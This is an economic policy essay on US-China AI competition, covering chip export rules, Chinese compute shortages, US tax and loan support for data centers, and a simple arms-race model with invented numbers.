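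Low prices attract users, but each one brings in little revenue. MiniMax's total revenue for those nine months, including sales to businesses, was less than $2 for each of its roughly 28 million monthly users. A company could try to make up for low prices with volume, but that is hard when chips are short. Alibaba has a better reason to give models away, because people who use them may also pay for its cloud services.

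### How chip rules raise the cost

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got around this partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia.

A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, not the Bank for International Settlements) is meant to stop that. It has been in force since November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center using advanced American chips now needs a license to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The bureau said in its announcement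 (BIS, 2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. This suggests that the rule was a reaction to a rival and not just a routine update to trade law.

Restrictions lower r or s by raising the price of a unit of capability. If that price rises by half, a reinvestment rate of 0.3 falls to 0.2, even though customers pay as much as before. If no legal supplier is left, the restriction becomes a limit that offering more money can't raise.

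Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months or so to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. That is a worst case, since some licenses may be granted and nobody yet knows how the government will interpret "significant". But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said publicly that his company's next model may also take longer. These companies would probably also lose customers if their releases slowed.

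OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile made distillation harder. Distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one, helped Chinese developers build good models cheaply. The Business Times reports that better safeguards are one reason Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release. The computing rule could delay it to early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both the safeguards and the rule as blocking methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. In Sytsma's model, less distillation would make the leader's quality advantage fade more slowly.

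The rule may even make computing cheaper for American companies. Asian data centers have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 percent, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. Other things may have contributed to the drop, and a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

### Plenty of electricity, too few chips

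China's electricity use rose by about 5 percent in 2025, to more than 10,000 terawatt-hours, according to its National Energy Administration. The increase was slightly more than all the world's data centers used that year. China has more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity and another 20 under construction, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). Running all 24 gigawatts at full power for a year would use about 2 percent of the country's electricity.

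Cheap power can partly make up for poor chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips could do about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but used about four times as much electricity. That would be a serious drawback in Northern Virginia, but it is a much smaller one in Inner Mongolia, where power is cheaper.

But it takes a lot of Huawei chips, and China can't make enough. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports a shortage of packaging substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on them by 2030. Huawei's chip unit and other designers need the same boards.

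Alibaba shows most clearly that chips, rather than money or demand, are the binding limit. Its cloud revenue grew by 53 percent in a year, and it has just raised new capital. Yet TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that changes in computing policy might force Alibaba to lower its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. He also said that its capital spending might fall somewhat. He expects cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 percent in the next fiscal year.

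The shortage hurts training more than everyday use. Tencent's managers think Chinese chips are good enough to serve customers, so the companies can keep earning while their next models are late. Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, is more optimistic. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and he expects them to handle the largest training runs by early 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). After 2027, most of Alibaba's new AI chips should come from its own chip unit, T-Head. But Wu has a commercial interest in sounding confident because Alibaba sells those chips, and T-Head presumably needs substrates too.

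### What American taxpayers already pay for

American public support is harder to see because most of it isn't spending on AI. The government's AI contracts are small. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The maximum total of $800 million is about 3 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

Tax treatment is worth far more. A law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full price of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they start using it. If a company with large profits buys $100 billion of servers, the deduction saves it $21 billion in tax that year at the federal rate of 21 percent. Under the normal five-year schedule, it would save $4.2 billion in the first year and the rest later. The government is in effect lending the company the difference, almost $17 billion,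 without interest.

A company that buys more equipment every year gets a bigger loan each time and can keep putting off the tax, so this support is most generous during a boom. Once the company stops growing, the tax falls due and the support becomes a burden. It also does little for companies without taxable profits, such as OpenAI.

The federal government also lends and invests. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion toward restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel as grants. States give up tax revenue as well. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost it $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to the state legislature's audit commission.

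### The dispute over a federal backstop

At a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it easier to finance AI chips and data centers. After an outcry, she said the word had muddied her point and OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for chip factories. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major AI developers, so others would replace any that failed.

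Loan guarantees are attractive because they appear to cost almost nothing. Suppose an AI company can borrow $10 billion at 9 percent on its own, or at 5 percent if the government promises to repay the lenders. The guarantee saves the company $400 million a year. If there is a 10 percent chance that the company defaults and the lenders would then lose half their money, taxpayers can expect to lose $500 million. Under federal accounting rules, the government would record a cost of about that amount rather than the full $10 billion. But AI companies would probably default together, leaving the government with all the losses in the same year.

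In a letter to the White House in October 2025, OpenAI had proposed extending a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment, which would be more expensive than guarantees. Companies never have to pay back a credit, unlike the early deduction. If half of the four big cloud companies' capex for 2026 qualified, the credit would cost about $130 billion, or 13 percent of US military spending in 2025.

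### Would the government replace private investors?

If private investors withdrew while China kept building, the US government would face strong pressure to step in. It has before rescued companies it considered strategically important. In 1971 Congress guaranteed up to $250 million of loans to Lockheed, a major maker of military aircraft, and Lockheed eventually repaid them. Officials already write export rules to keep China behind, and they would be reluctant to leave American data centers half-finished.

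AI would then become much more like an ordinary defense burden. If taxpayers paid for half of the capital spending that the four big cloud companies plan for 2026, the American defense burden would rise from 3.1 to about 4.3 percent of GDP. That would count as a military spending boom by Balima and colleagues' definition, and judging by past booms, the government would borrow most of the money. The industry would also face the complaints about cost that it avoided while investors were paying.

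It wouldn't be quite ordinary, though, because data centers would still have customers. Taxpayers might even get some of their money back if the government took shares in return for its funding, as it did with Intel.

There are also good reasons to expect the government to do much less:

- Companies with cash would probably buy a bankrupt rival's chips, so the country would lose little capability.
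- The military needs only a small part of the computing that companies are building. It could rent what it needs without supporting the whole industry.
- Voters who already object to data centers and electricity bills would probably object to paying for the data centers as well.
- Slowing China down is cheaper than building faster. The November rule costs American taxpayers almost nothing, though it does cost American chip makers some sales.

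The case for public money would also depend on why investors left. If AI had disappointed them, the government would have less to fear from China's AI. The case would be much stronger if interest rates had jumped or a big borrower had failed, because the technology would be as valuable as before. I think partial support, such as loans for power plants and contracts for favored developers, would be more likely than a rescue of the whole industry.

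### One side short of investors, the other short of chips

The equations with revenue can show how the two limits interact. Let x be American capability and y Chinese capability. American investors supply new capability in proportion to what exists, at a rate i, so that their money is separate from the customers' money in r. Chinese companies can add at most c units a year because of the chip shortage:

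dx/dt = ky − (a − r − i)x

dy/dt = the smaller of lx − (b − s)y and c

In this invented example, both fatigue coefficients are 0.20 and both reaction coefficients are 0.15. American customers and investors each contribute 0.15. Chinese customers contribute only 0.05, because prices are low and chips are expensive. The American side starts with 100 units and the Chinese side with 40, and the chip shortage limits China to 5 more units a year.

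| American / Chinese capability | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chip shortage, investors stay | 229 / 105 | 535 / 250 | 1,252 / 586 |
| Chip shortage, investors stay | 215 / 65 | 429 / 90 | 806 / 115 |
| Chip shortage, investors leave after year 5 | 215 / 65 | 219 / 90 | 239 / 115 |
| The same, but China's chip supply also doubles after year 5 | 215 / 65 | 228 / 115 | 271 / 165 |

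Without a chip shortage, China's capability stays at a little under half the American level, even though its revenue covers only a quarter of its fatigue, because it is responding to a rival whose investors pay for growth. With a shortage, China falls far behind, and American capability is 20 percent lower by year 10 because the United States has less to react to. The American reduction is probably smaller in reality, since American companies react mostly to each other.

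When investors leave, American capability stops growing almost at once, while China's keeps growing at the same slow pace. American capability doesn't shrink, but only because the equation still includes spending in response to China, almost 10 units a year at that point, which the government or companies with their own cash would have to fund. Without that money, American capability would fall by 5 percent a year. Holding it steady would take about 11 units a year of outside money, compared with the 32 that investors had been supplying, so a government that only wanted to keep its lead could spend about a third as much as the investors it replaced.

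Much depends on whether China's chip supply or American investors' willingness to wait changes first. Alibaba expects its own chip supply to grow through 2027 and 2028 and its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. S&P expects the big American builders' cash flow to turn positive in about 2029, so their investors may still be waiting while China's chip shortage is expected to ease.
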